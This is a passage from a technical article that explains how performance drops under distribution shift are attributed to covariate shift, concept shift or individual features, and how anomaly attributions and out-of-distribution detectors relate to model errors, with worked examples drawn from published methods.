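Zhang and colleagues saw the same effect in a simulation in which only the relation between feature and answer changed. The feature's own distribution got no share of the loss when the graph was correct, but both mechanisms got a share when the arrow was reversed.

The method also assumes that the analyst has recorded every relevant variable and that every kind of case in the new data also appears in the old data, because reweighting can't make up for cases that were never recorded. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that without this overlap, the usual notion of concept shift isn't well defined. For example, if a hospital has never treated children, its records can't show whether the relation between symptoms and outcome has changed for children. The paper proposes a substitute that is well defined in such cases and an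 algorithm to estimate it from samples.

### A mortality model moves south

The method's results depend on the model as well as the data. Zhang and colleagues trained two networks on handwritten digits whose colour was correlated with the label. Ordinary training produced a network that relied on colour, while training designed to protect the group on which the network did worst produced one that hardly did. When the researchers changed the link between colour and label in the test images, the method attributed the first network's loss of accuracy to that change but attributed almost no loss to it for the second network.

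In their main case study, they trained a model to predict deaths using intensive care records from four hospitals in the Midwestern United States, then applied it to four hospitals in the South. They first removed many older patients from the Midwestern data to create a shift of known origin. They also used only 250 Southern records, to imitate a hospital that had just started using a model. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, was 0.0366 worse in the South. The method attributed 0.0108 of this, or 29.5%, to the shift in age.

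The researchers then tested that figure by adding older Midwestern patients to the training data and retraining the model. This improved its Southern score by 10.8% and closed 36.6% of the gap between the regions. Retraining on the Southern records, alone or merged with the Midwestern ones, helped less. This is good evidence for the age attribution, partly because the researchers had introduced the shift themselves. They didn't test the shares the method attributed to other mechanisms, such as patients' vital signs given their age and demographics.

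Those shares could be quite inaccurate, because importance weights are hard to estimate. In a simulation where Zhang and colleagues could calculate the exact answer, the true share of the changed relation was 0.169. With 5,000 samples, the estimate was typically off by about 0.17 (a mean squared error of 0.030), which is as large as the share itself. With 50,000 samples, the typical error fell to about 0.04.

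*Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts*, a 2025 paper, applies the same idea to software that outlines structures in medical images. One candidate mechanism is the annotation protocol, the rules experts follow when drawing the correct outlines. A model's score can fall because experts at a second hospital draw the outlines differently, even if the scanners are the same.

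### Doing without the graph

Few teams know the causal graph of their data. Harvineet Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, replace it with a sequence of statistical tests called SHIFT. Let L(a, b) be the model's average loss when the inputs come from dataset a and the relation between input and answer comes from dataset b. The total change in loss then splits into two steps:

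$$L(\text{new},\text{new})-L(\text{old},\text{old})=\bigl[L(\text{new},\text{old})-L(\text{old},\text{old})\bigr]+\bigl[L(\text{new},\text{new})-L(\text{new},\text{old})\bigr]$$

The first bracket is the effect of covariate shift, and the second is that of the changed relation. The order is fixed, with the inputs changing first, so the recovery model's 12 points would divide into 1 and 11. SHIFT then tests whether either part has seriously harmed any reasonably large subgroup and, if so, whether a shift in one or a few features could explain the harm.

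Measuring accuracy by subgroup can reveal failures that barely change the overall average. Giobergia, de Alfaro and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Interpretable Subgroup Drifts*, give the example of an income model that becomes inaccurate for women under 36 in private employment, about 10% of the census data. If accuracy for that group fell by 20 points, overall accuracy would fall by only 2 points.

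Singh and colleagues applied SHIFT to a model that predicts which patients will have an unplanned return to hospital. They trained it at an academic hospital and transferred it to a safety-net hospital (one that treats many poor and uninsured patients), where its accuracy was 6.1% lower. In a subgroup that made up 41.8% of the patients there, it was 15.4% lower. The number of emergency visits best accounted for both kinds of shift. The researchers suspected that this feature's definition had changed, and they found that the two hospitals had extracted it differently. After the researchers corrected the extraction, the test for harm from covariate shift was no longer significant.

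Here performance attribution led to a fault that someone could repair, and the repair had a measurable effect. But SHIFT lists a feature as a possible explanation when its test fails to rule that feature out. With a small dataset, the test can rule out few features, so the list could be long and mostly wrong. Singh and colleagues rely on a human expert to find the true cause among the listed features, as they did themselves by reading the extraction code.

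Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2025), in *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution*, look directly for the features whose relation to the answer has changed. They keep the old model h fixed and fit a correction to its output, using labelled new data:

$$\text{new prediction}=h(x)+\sum_j \delta_j x_j$$

For yes-or-no answers, the sum is on the log-odds scale. A penalty on the total size of the δs pushes most of them to zero, and the method reports the features whose δ stays non-zero, which in the recovery example would be B. When the researchers planted changes in three health datasets, their best variant separated changed features from unchanged ones with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.99. Comparing the Shapley values of a model trained on old data with those of a model trained on new data gave 0.76 to 0.82. With 100 labelled new records from one of the datasets, the best variant found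 more than half of the changed features at a false-positive rate of 5%.

On the same three datasets without planted changes, a correction using less than a third of the features recovered 90% of the lost performance, and sometimes a single feature was enough. Reweighting the old data for covariate shift recovered at most 15%. In one dataset, which compared Covid patients before and after the Omicron variant arrived, the top feature was respiratory failure. Its correction was negative, which fits medical reports that Omicron affected the lungs less.

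Covariate shift can still matter. Lyu and colleagues had split the data in ways that would produce concept shift, and they suspect that reweighting did badly because the samples were too small. By contrast, when Zhang and colleagues studied tumour detection in tissue images from five hospitals, their method attributed most of the lost accuracy to changes in the images and little to changes in the relation between image and diagnosis.

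Failed reweighting also distorts any procedure that attributes to concept shift whatever other causes don't explain. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration in Credit Risk Model Validation* (2026) proposes such a procedure for lenders. It tests first for a change in the mix of borrowers, then for covariate shift, and attributes the remaining gap to the model's own degradation. If the reweighting recovers too little, the procedure attributes too much of the gap to the model, and a lender may rebuild it when only the borrowers have changed.

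### Whether a feature still helps the model

*Interpretable Model Drift Detection* (Panda, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) presents TRIPODD, a method that tests whether each feature's effect on the model's loss has changed. It hides a feature by setting it to zero, measures how much the loss rises, and repeats this with different sets of other features also hidden. If the rise differs enough between old and new data for any of these sets, TRIPODD flags the feature. The method needs labels for both the old and the new data.

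Suppose the recovery model predicts recovery for patients without the chronic illness and no recovery for those with it. With B hidden, it predicts recovery for everyone. On the old data its error rate would then be 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 70% = 40%, compared with 20% with B visible. On the new data the error rate with B hidden is 0.45 × 10% + 0.55 × 50% = 32%, the same as with B visible, so B no longer helps the model. TRIPODD would flag B and never A, which the model ignores. But it wouldn't show how much of the 12-point rise in error came from the larger share of ill patients and how much came from the new treatment.

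Panda and colleagues compared TRIPODD with a KS test on each feature and with a test of each feature's distribution given the others. Those two tests use only the inputs. On five real data streams, including electricity prices and air quality, both signalled drift at every window, so their alarms gave no information about the model, while TRIPODD signalled drift at only some windows. When the researchers retrained the model after each alarm, average performance with TRIPODD was the best or joint best of all the detectors on four of the streams, and third on the fifth.

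They also built a dataset in which the rule changed from "exactly one of x₁ and x₂, or x₃" to "x₁ or x₃". TRIPODD identified the features involved, and the input-only tests found none of them. On a set of emails whose readers switched their interest from space to medicine, however, TRIPODD and the simple KS test both picked words about the two topics.

### Doing without labels

*Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (Decker, Thon and colleagues, 2024) addresses the usual situation in software monitoring, where the old data is labelled and the new data is not. Its method, Explanatory Performance Estimation (XPE), has three steps.

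First, XPE pairs each new input with an old one. It uses optimal transport, a mathematical technique for matching two distributions, to choose the pairs that minimize the sum of squared distances between partners. The old partner represents what the new input would have looked like without the shift. Second, XPE copies the partner's label to the new input. Third, it resets subsets of the new input's features to the partner's values, calculates the model's loss each time, and uses Shapley values to divide the total change in loss among the features.

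Suppose a new patient is 70 with a temperature of 98.6, and the patient matched to her is 69 with a temperature of 37 and survived. The model's loss is 0.90 on the new patient's record and 0.10 on the matched patient's. Changing only the new patient's temperature to 37 lowers her loss to 0.15, while changing only her age to 69 lowers it to 0.80. Temperature accounts for (0.70 + 0.75)/2 = 0.725 of the 0.80 increase in loss, and age for (0.05 + 0.10)/2 = 0.075.

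All of this depends on the copied labels. Decker and colleagues call a shift ε-approximately label-preserving if the distribution of correct answers for any old input differs by at most ε from the distribution for its shifted version. The difference is in total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the loss never exceeds 1 in size, the estimated loss is then close to the true one:

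$$|\text{true loss}-\text{estimated loss}|\le 2\varepsilon$$

The bound holds because changing the distribution of answers by ε changes the average of a quantity between −1 and 1 by at most 2ε. This is true for every input, so it is true for the average over inputs. The bound describes how the error grows as the assumption fails, but a team can't use it to detect the failure, because measuring ε requires labels for the new data.

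The assumption is reasonable for many hardware faults. A scratched lens, for example, changes the picture of a digit but not which digit it is. Decker and colleagues tested XPE with a LeNet, a small image network, and applied eight corruptions of this kind (including fog, added brightness, random noise and a zigzag line) to four image datasets. They restored random sets of 64 pixels to their original values and measured how well the attributions for those pixels correlated with the actual change in loss.

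They ran the same test on two shortcuts that resemble common monitoring practice. "Important and drifted" keeps a feature's ordinary Shapley value if a KS test detects a shift in that feature, and otherwise sets it to zero. "Change in attribution" takes the absolute difference between a feature's Shapley values before and after the shift. The table averages the published correlations over the eight corruptions.

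| Dataset | XPE | Important and drifted | Change in attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.67 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Clothing | 0.72 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Abdominal scans | 0.54 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

Across all 32 combinations, XPE's correlations ranged from 0.25 to 0.82 and averaged 0.62, while both shortcuts averaged about 0.07. One reason the shortcuts did worse is that a model can rely on a feature and still predict well despite the way that feature has shifted. In one example, a zigzag line made the network classify a 4 as a 9. XPE highlighted only the part of the line that closed the top of the 4, although the rest of the zigzag had also changed the image.

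The comparison favours XPE in two ways. Every corruption preserved the label by design, and the copied labels were correct more than 85% of the time. The score also measures how well a method predicts what happens when pixels are shifted back, which XPE calculates, whereas the shortcuts divide up the model's output rather than its loss. Even so, the test measures what a team wants to know when it uses either shortcut to find out why accuracy fell, and on these images the team would have learned almost nothing.

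XPE did much worse on tabular data, which is what most drift dashboards monitor. Decker and colleagues deleted a quarter of the values in one column, filled the gaps with the column's average, and compared XPE's attribution for that column with the true change in loss. Over four datasets and two kinds of model, the correlation was between 0.03 and 0.12 in seven of the eight cases and 0.43 in the other. Correlations for the shortcuts ranged from −0.15 to 0.10. XPE's correlation was usually higher, but a correlation of 0.1 is too weak to guide a repair.

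### Why some assumption is unavoidable

Without labels, the hospital's estimate of the recovery model's error rate depends on what it assumes. If it assumes pure covariate shift, it reweights the old records and gets 21%. If it assumes that labels are preserved, as XPE does, it gets 0.45 × 10% + 0.50 × 30% + 0.05 × 90% = 24%. The last term covers the 5% of new patients who are ill but have a partner in the old data who is not, since ill patients make up 55% of the new data and 50% of the old. Nine in ten of those partners recovered, whereas the model predicts no recovery for anyone who is ill. The true rate is 32%, but the unlabelled data cannot be used to tell which of the three figures is right.

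A better method could not remove this dependence. The error rate on new data is the average, over the new inputs, of the chance that the correct answer differs from the model's. Unlabelled data contains the inputs but not the correct answers, so the same data could come from a case where the model is always right or one where it is always wrong. An estimator would give the same estimate in both cases, and that estimate would be badly wrong in at least one of them.

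Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) show in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that even someone who knows the complete old distribution and the complete distribution of new inputs can't estimate accuracy on those inputs without an assumption about the shift. So no single method works for every kind of shift. Reweighting by the ratio of new to old P(x) gives the right answer under covariate shift, and reweighting by the ratio of new to old P(y) does so under label shift. A team that picks the wrong one gets a precise-looking estimate with no sign of the error.

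The lack of labels also limits what a model can learn from the new data. *Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) describes a case in which the new labels might follow either of two features, and no amount of labelled old data and unlabelled new data can determine which. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves a related result for models that return a set of possible answers meant to contain the correct one with a chosen probability. Without labels or further assumptions, the new data does not restrict how its inputs relate to their labels.

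A performance attribution made without labels has the same problem, because it divides up an estimated loss. If the estimate misses the effect of the new treatment, no division of it can attribute the 10.5 points to the treatment. Deciding whether to assume that the labels are preserved requires knowledge of how the data came about. Finding dirt on a lens gives an engineer good reason to assume so, while a doctor who has heard about the new treatment has good reason not to.

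According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), engineers can use lineage metadata, which records each feature's sources and transformations, to trace a fault to the table or processing run that introduced it, but not to learn how the fault affected the model. The paper therefore tests data faults and population changes together, since a fault that did little harm among last year's patients may do more among this year's.

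## Does an anomaly attribution explain the input, the detector or the model's error?

An error rate is measured over a group of records, so performance attribution can't explain an alarm about one patient. For a single record, monitoring tools offer an anomaly attribution, often as a bar chart. It might divide up a measure of how unusual the record is compared with past records, the score a particular detector gave it, or the gap between a model's prediction and the outcome. Only the gap depends on the hospital's risk model, and nobody can calculate it until the patient's outcome is known.

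### Two sensors that disagree

Statisticians often measure how unusual a record is by its Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of correlations between features. If x holds the record's features, μ their averages and Σ their covariance matrix (each feature's variance and each pair's covariance), the squared distance is

$$d^2(x)=(x-\mu)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)$$

Suppose a ward tracks a patient's temperature with two sensors whose readings have a correlation of 0.9. On a standardised scale, where the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, one sensor reads 1 and the other reads −1. Neither reading is odd, since almost a third of normally distributed readings lie at least that far from the average. But the pair is very unusual:

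$$d^2=\frac{1^2-2(0.9)(1)(-1)+(-1)^2}{1-0.9^2}=\frac{3.8}{0.19}=20$$

A common cutoff for the squared distance with two features is 7.4, which only 2.5% of normally distributed pairs exceed. If both sensors had read 1, the squared distance would have been about 1.05.

Mayrhofer and Filzmoser (2022), in *Multivariate outlier explanations using Shapley values and Mahalanobis distances*, divide the squared distance among the features with Shapley values. To leave a feature out, they replace it with its average. The sum over all subsets of features then reduces to a short formula, in which ω_jk is an entry of Σ⁻¹:

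$$\phi_k=(x_k-\mu_k)\sum_j \omega_{jk}\,(x_j-\mu_j)$$

Each sensor gets 10. This divides the 20 correctly, but it can't help a nurse decide which sensor to replace. If the patient's temperature is above average, the second sensor is broken, and if it is below average, the first one is. The readings are the same either way, so any formula that uses only these readings and past data gives the same answer. Mayrhofer and Filzmoser also calculate how much of the distance comes from pairs of features, which describes this case better. About 18.9 of the 20 comes from the combination of the two readings and only 0.5 from each sensor by itself.

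The formula can also attribute the anomaly to the wrong sensor. Suppose the second sensor gets stuck at its average, 0, while the first correctly reads 2. The squared distance is 21.1. The formula multiplies each feature's share by its distance from the average, so it assigns 0 to the stuck sensor and all 21.1 to the working one.

Engineers who monitor factories call the squared distance Hotelling's T² statistic, and they have the same difficulty dividing it. *Multivariate Statistical Process Control Charts and the Problem of Interpretation* (2009) points out that T² can be split into independent parts in more than one way. For the readings 1 and −1, if an engineer counts the first sensor first, it gets 1 and the second sensor gets the remaining 19. Counting in the other order swaps the two numbers. In *Contribution plots for Statistical Process Control*, Van den Kerkhof, Vanlaer and colleagues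 analyse a related problem called smearing. A faulty sensor changes the contributions of healthy ones, so a chart may highlight a healthy sensor and obscure the faulty one.

Some recent work still treats these contributions as responsibility. *Statistical Process Monitoring of Functional Linear Models* (2026) proposes that analysts flag a component as "responsible" for an alarm when its contribution to T² exceeds a limit. If the analyst keeps every term in the underlying sum, this contribution equals Mayrhofer and Filzmoser's Shapley value. Because the two temperature sensors have equal variances, they would have equal limits, and the rule would flag both or neither.

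Finding the broken sensor requires new information, such as a third thermometer or a deliberate change to the system. *LaplaceDiag* (2026) presents a method that estimates how each pump or valve in a plant affects the sensors, then checks for changes in those effects. Because the commands to the pumps varied independently, the method could estimate each pump's effects separately, and it resolved many pump faults that a comparison method had left ambiguous. But when the fault was in the feed pressure, it identified an affected part of the plant instead of the root cause.

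### Dividing up a detector's score

Many detectors use more complicated scores than a distance. An autoencoder, for example, is a network that learns to compress records and rebuild them, and its anomaly score is usually the error in the rebuilt record. To apply Shapley values to such a score, an analyst has to decide what the score would be if some of the features were missing. Takeishi and Kawahara (2020), in *On Anomaly Interpretation via Shapley Values*, let the missing features take whatever nearby values make the record look most normal. If e is the anomaly score and S the set of features that keep their values, then

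$$v(S)=\min_{y\ \text{near}\ x,\; y_S=x_S} e(y)$$

The choice matters for the stuck sensor. If the score is the squared distance and the search is unrestricted, fixing only the first sensor's reading of 2 gives a lowest possible score of 4, reached when the other sensor reads 1.8. Fixing only the stuck sensor's 0 gives a lowest score of 0, and fixing both gives 21.1. The Shapley values are then 12.5 for the healthy sensor and 8.5 for the stuck one, compared with 21.1 and 0 when the average replaces a missing reading. Mayrhofer and Filzmoser describe filling in averages as equivalent to measuring the remaining features on their own, but this holds only for uncorrelated features. These sensors are correlated, so pairing the average with a reading of 2 itself creates an odd combination.

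To test whether the values locate a fault, Takeishi and Kawahara took normal records from six datasets and altered one randomly chosen feature. They moved it by one to two standard deviations or, in the dataset with yes-or-no features, flipped it. They repeated this 100 times and calculated the mean reciprocal rank, which is the average of 1 divided by the altered feature's position in the ranking. The result is 1 if the altered feature always ranks first and 0.5 if it always ranks second. The table shows the results for their method with four detectors. The expected result for a random ranking is calculated from the number of features.

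| Dataset (number of features) | Random ranking | Gaussian mixture | Autoencoder, rebuilding error | Autoencoder, likelihood bound | Autoencoder and mixture combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid (6) | 0.41 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| BreastW (9) | 0.31 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| U2R (10) | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| Lympho (59) | 0.08 | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Musk (166) | 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.38 |
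| Arrhythmia (274) | 0.02 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.04 |

The values are mostly well above chance, so the attributions contain information about the fault. They also depend heavily on the detector. Takeishi and Kawahara report that all the detectors detected anomalies similarly well, yet on the Arrhythmia data the result was 0.58 with a Gaussian mixture (a sum of several bell-shaped distributions) and 0.04 with the combined model. A team that switches detectors could get a different explanation for the same faulty record without catching more faults.

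For real anomalies, nobody knew which features were at fault. As a substitute, Takeishi and Kawahara used the feature whose distribution differed most between the normal and anomalous records, and checked where their method ranked it. On Thyroid, the method scored between 0.54 and 1. On BreastW, it scored 0.28, 0.38 and 0.31 with three of the detectors, about what a random ranking would give, and 0.55 with the fourth. The substitute is itself a kind of shift score, so even perfect agreement would show only that the method had found a feature that differs between the two groups. Takeishi and Kawahara acknowledge that rigorously locating a fault requires a causal model of the system.

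Attributions of this kind can still save an analyst time. In *ACE*, Zhang, Marwah and colleagues (2019) fitted a linear model to a detector's scores around a flagged record and based each feature's contribution on its weight multiplied by its value. In one set of network logs, this led them to scanning activity that people had overlooked. They caution that the contributions may not directly reveal an anomaly's root cause. A variant of ACE also includes a term that rewards uneven contributions, because a few large contributions are easier for an analyst to read. Some of the unevenness therefore comes from that term and not from the detector.

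In *Sequential Feature Explanations for Anomaly Detection*, Siddiqui, Fern and colleagues (2015) judged an explanation by how few features an analyst needed to see to recognise a true anomaly. They trained a simulated analyst on labelled records, then showed it a flagged record's features one at a time, in the order the explanation ranked them. But a detector can flag a true anomaly for irrelevant reasons, and then even an accurate account of those reasons won't help the analyst. The researchers treat this as outside an explanation method's control and assume, when designing their methods, that the detector's reasons are relevant.

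### Detectors that are right for the wrong reasons

In image inspection, that assumption often fails. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to people's gestures, and researchers use his name for models that get right answers from the wrong features. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues, 2020) looked for this effect in three kinds of detector. One of its two datasets contains photographs of manufactured goods in which people have marked the defects.

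The researchers calculated how much each pixel contributed to the anomaly score and compared this map with the marked defect using cosine similarity, which here runs from 0% for no overlap to 100% for identical patterns. Their Clever Hans score is the detector's AUROC, as a percentage, minus this similarity. The highest score was 76 points, for a deep network inspecting toothbrushes. Its AUROC was 96.4%, so the similarity between its map and the marked defects must have been only about 20%.

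In a photograph of a bottle with a large patch of contamination in the middle, an autoencoder's anomaly score came mostly from fine details near the rim, because the autoencoder could rebuild the contamination more easily than some normal patterns at the edge. In a photograph of wood with small holes, another detector's score came mostly from the grain. That detector measures distances to past images, but with so many pixels it in effect measures the distance to the average image, and ordinary grain differs from the average too. Kauffmann and colleagues therefore attribute this reliance on irrelevant details to the structure of the detectors more than to their training data. They found that combining several detectors reduced it.

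A poor match could also come from the method that assigned the contributions to pixels. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024), a later paper with some of the same authors, provides a stronger test because it changes the images. It studied a simple detector that scores a photograph by its pixel-by-pixel distance from the nearest defect-free photographs. According to the attributions, the score came largely from the defect but also from very fine detail across the background. If that was right, smoothing away the fine detail would lower every photograph's score, and defects that had exceeded the alarm threshold would fall below it.

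The researchers replaced the software that shrinks the photographs with a better version that smooths them. The simple detector then missed 26% of defects, up from 4%. Its F1 score, which combines missed defects and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, fell from 0.92 to 0.80. PatchCore, a much more sophisticated detector, fell from 0.92 to 0.85. When the researchers blurred the simple detector's input from the start, its F1 score was 0.94 with the old software and 0.93 with the new.

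In this case an attribution did explain a detector. It implied a particular weakness, an intervention confirmed it, and a repair based on it worked. But the explanation applies only to that detector. If a factory used a separate model to grade its products from the same photographs, the new software might reduce that model's accuracy more, less or not at all. The explanation also doesn't establish whether such a model is wrong more often about the items that a detector flags.

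### Attributing the gap between prediction and outcome

Once the outcome is known, a team can examine the model's error directly. In *Black-Box Anomaly Attribution* (2023), Idé and Abe consider a model f that predicts a number, such as a building's electricity use, and a record whose actual outcome y is far from the prediction f(x). They prove that three popular feature attribution methods give each feature the same score whether they are applied to the prediction or to the gap, f(x) − y. They call such methods deviation-agnostic because the scores don't depend on the actual outcome.

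One of these methods is integrated gradients. It moves in a straight line from a baseline input x⁰ to the actual input x and averages the model's slope along the way:

$$\text{IG}_i=(x_i-x_i^0)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\Big(x^0+\alpha(x-x^0)\Big)\,d\alpha$$

Subtracting y from f moves the whole surface up or down without changing any slope, so the scores stay the same. Shapley values are computed from differences between values of v(S), and y cancels in those differences because v(S) falls by y for every set S. The third method, LIME, fits a linear model to f at points sampled around the input. Subtracting y changes that model's constant term but not its feature weights, which are the scores.

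For example, let f = 3x₁ + x₂, with an input of (1, 1) and a baseline of (0, 0). The prediction is 4, which is exactly right if the true value y is 4, 6 too low if y is 10, and 6 too high if y is −2. In all three cases, integrated gradients and Shapley values give x₁ a score of 3 and x₂ a score of 1, and LIME's weights are also 3 and 1. The scores sum to 4, the difference between the predictions at the input and at the baseline, even when the model has made no error.

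When several methods agree on a cause, their agreement is weak evidence because it comes from the mathematical relationship between them. Idé and Abe also show that Shapley values match integrated gradients averaged over many baselines, up to second-order terms, and that LIME's weights correspond to the slope of integrated gradients close to the input.

### How far the theorems reach

Idé and Abe conclude that these methods "cannot be a viable solution for anomaly attribution", but their theorems don't prove a claim that broad. In their proof for Shapley values, they cite the linearity of f(x) − y in y, but the cancellation actually requires y to be in a separate term from x. The log loss commonly used for yes-or-no outcomes is also linear in y, but it multiplies y by the model's log-odds, which depends on x, so attributions of the log loss do depend on the outcome.

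The theorems also don't apply to the squared loss, (f(x) − y)². When y is 10, the loss is 36 at the input and 100 at the baseline. Its Shapley values are −48 for x₁ and −16 for x₂, which sum to the difference, −64. When y is −2, the Shapley values are 24 and 8. Idé and Abe's own anomaly score is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to the outcome. When errors follow a normal distribution, this score is the squared loss apart from constants, so a team could apply Shapley values to it and get results that depend on y. For the same reason, the theorems don't apply to XPE, the method that divides a change in loss among features by matching each new record with an old one.

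An attribution that depends on y may still not explain the gap. The two negative values for y = 10 mean that both features lowered the loss, because they moved the prediction from 0 at the baseline to 4, which is closer to 10. They explain why the loss is 36 rather than 100, but an engineer wants to know why it isn't 0. When y is 4, the values are −12 and −4 even though the prediction is perfect. An attribution of loss explains a difference from the baseline, so its usefulness depends on whether the baseline is a sensible comparison. XPE's matched records are meant to provide such a baseline.

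### Correcting the input to fit the outcome

Idé and Abe's remedy is likelihood compensation, which first appeared in Idé, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2021), in *Anomaly Attribution with Likelihood Compensation*. It looks for the smallest correction δ to the input that would bring the model's prediction into line with the outcome:

$$\delta^*=\arg\min_{\delta}\left\{\frac{\bigl(y-f(x+\delta)\bigr)^2}{2\sigma^2}+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i\delta_i^2+\nu\sum_i|\delta_i|\right\}$$

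Here σ² is the model's typical squared error on similar records. The λ term discourages large corrections, and the ν term is a sparsity penalty that pushes most corrections to zero. The method only requires running the model on new inputs, without training data or access to the model's internals.

When y is 10, the prediction has to rise by 6, so any correction with 3δ₁ + δ₂ = 6 makes the prediction equal y. If a slight sparsity penalty is the only penalty, the correction with the lowest penalty adds 2 to x₁ and leaves x₂ alone, because a change in x₁ has three times the effect of the same change in x₂.

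| Outcome y | Gap f(x) − y | Attribution of the gap (x₁, x₂) | Attribution of the squared loss (x₁, x₂) | Likelihood compensation (x₁, x₂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 3, 1 | −12, −4 | 0, 0 |
| 10 | −6 | 3, 1 | −48, −16 | 2, 0 |
| −2 | 6 | 3, 1 | 24, 8 | −2, 0 |

The corrections are in the same units as the input. They are zero when the prediction is right, and they change sign when the gap between y and the prediction does. They also depend on the penalty. With a slight λ penalty and no sparsity penalty, the corrections for y = 10 are 1.8 to x₁ and 0.6 to x₂.

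Idé and Abe confirmed the difference on a wave-shaped function of two inputs. They gave the same input an outcome of 1 in one case and −1 in the other, and only likelihood compensation returned different scores for the two. In housing data from Boston, one district was much cheaper than the model predicted, and the method's correction was to reduce the number of rooms per home. In Californian data, one district had an unusually high number of people per household, so this feature's simple shift from the average was large. Likelihood compensation and the other attribution methods all gave it a score near zero, because household size had almost no bearing on prices there. An unusual feature can thus have little to do with the model's error, even in a record where the model is badly wrong.

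They also compared how the methods ranked features for the five most anomalous records in each of three datasets. A method's top features are the quarter with the largest scores, ignoring signs. The table shows the average share of likelihood compensation's top features that were also among each other method's top features.

| Method | Boston housing | Californian housing | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|
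| LIME | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Shapley values | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Distance from the average | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The comparison measures agreement with likelihood compensation, not accuracy, because nobody knew the true causes of these gaps. If anything, it suggests that the outcome-blind methods usually identify the same main features as likelihood compensation. Likelihood compensation mainly adds a direction and a size. In the worked example, too, every method ranks x₁ first because the model is most sensitive to it.

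The most informative test was on an office building in India, where a commercial tool predicted hourly electricity use from 12 inputs about the weather and the time. The researchers couldn't see how the tool worked. In a month of data, two periods were anomalous, 2 October and 18–20 October. LIME showed a steady weekly pattern throughout, and the inputs' distances from their averages mostly followed the weather. On the anomalous days, likelihood compensation gave its largest corrections to the time of day and to the inputs that mark Saturdays and Sundays. This means the tool's predictions would have fitted better if those weekdays had been weekend days.

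The reason was public holidays on 2 October and Thursday 19 October, when many people were off work. Idé and Abe concluded that the building's equipment was probably fine and that the tool lacked full calendar information. The building professionals valued this result.

### When the inputs are correct

But 19 October was a Thursday, and the building's clock was right. Likelihood compensation assigned the gap to correct inputs because it can change only the inputs. A person had to look at a calendar to see that the fault lay in the model. An engineer who took the scores literally, without checking the calendar, might have looked for a fault in the timestamps.

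The same thing can happen in the worked example. An outcome of 10 could mean that the sensor for x₁ reads 2 too low, or that the sensor for x₂ reads 6 too low. Both sensors could be right and the relation could have changed to 3x₁ + 7x₂, or someone may have recorded the outcome wrongly. Likelihood compensation adds 2 to x₁ in all four cases, although this is right only in the first. Idé and Abe accept that no attribution method can work when y itself is badly wrong. The 2021 paper also acknowledges that it is hard to distinguish a poor model from an unusual record without the training data or the model's internals. It criticises LIME for assuming that the model is always right, but likelihood compensation also uses the model as the standard for finding what is wrong with the record.

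Lyu and colleagues' method for explaining concept shift is based on the opposite assumption. It leaves the inputs unchanged and corrects the model, so it would report a changed relation even if a sensor had slipped. Either correction can close the gap completely for a single record, so one record isn't enough to tell which is right.

Several records with known outcomes can narrow down the possible causes. If the relation has changed to 3x₁ + 7x₂, the prediction is too low by 6x₂, which is 0 when x₂ is 0 and 12 when x₂ is 2. A sensor for x₁ that reads 2 too low would instead make every prediction too low by 6. A constant gap of 6 could also come from a sensor for x₂ that reads 6 too low or a meter that overstates every outcome by 6, so an engineer would still have to check the instruments.

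## Does an unusual input or internal state mean a wrong output?

A high anomaly score does not establish that a model's output is wrong before the outcome is known. Suppose a hospital runs its model on 10,000 records, 500 of which are unusual, and the model is wrong about 20% of the unusual records and 4% of the ordinary ones. The model is still right about 400 of the 500 unusual records.

| | Right output | Wrong output | Total |
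|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual record | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Ordinary record | 9,120 | 380 | 9,500 |
| Total | 9,520 | 480 | 10,000 |

A detector that flagged exactly the 500 unusual records would have an AUROC of 1 for detecting unusual records. But it would catch only 100 of the 480 errors, and 400 of its 500 alarms would be for correct outputs. Its AUROC for detecting errors would be 0.58. The alarm is still informative, because a flagged record has a 20% chance of a wrong output, compared with 4.8% for records in general. Most errors occur on ordinary records because there are so many of them. Even if the model got every unusual record wrong, 380 of its 880 errors would be on ordinary records.

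*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) proposes a different target for monitors. It defines the scope of a model f as the set of inputs that the model gets right:

$$D_f=\{x : f(x)=\Omega(x)\}$$

where Ω(x) is the correct answer. A perfect monitor would accept every input in this set and reject all others. Two models trained on the same records have the same OOD inputs but usually different scopes, so a monitor for errors has to depend on the model. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) uses the same target and points out that even the training data often contains inputs the model gets wrong. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which deals with automatic aircraft landing, describes OOD detection as at best a rough proxy for errors.

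### How detectors use a network's activations and confidence

Many OOD detectors for neural networks depend on the model because they use values computed by the network that made the prediction. Feature-based detectors use its activations, usually from the last layer before the output. They measure how far the activations for a new input are from those for the training data, for example by the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class average.

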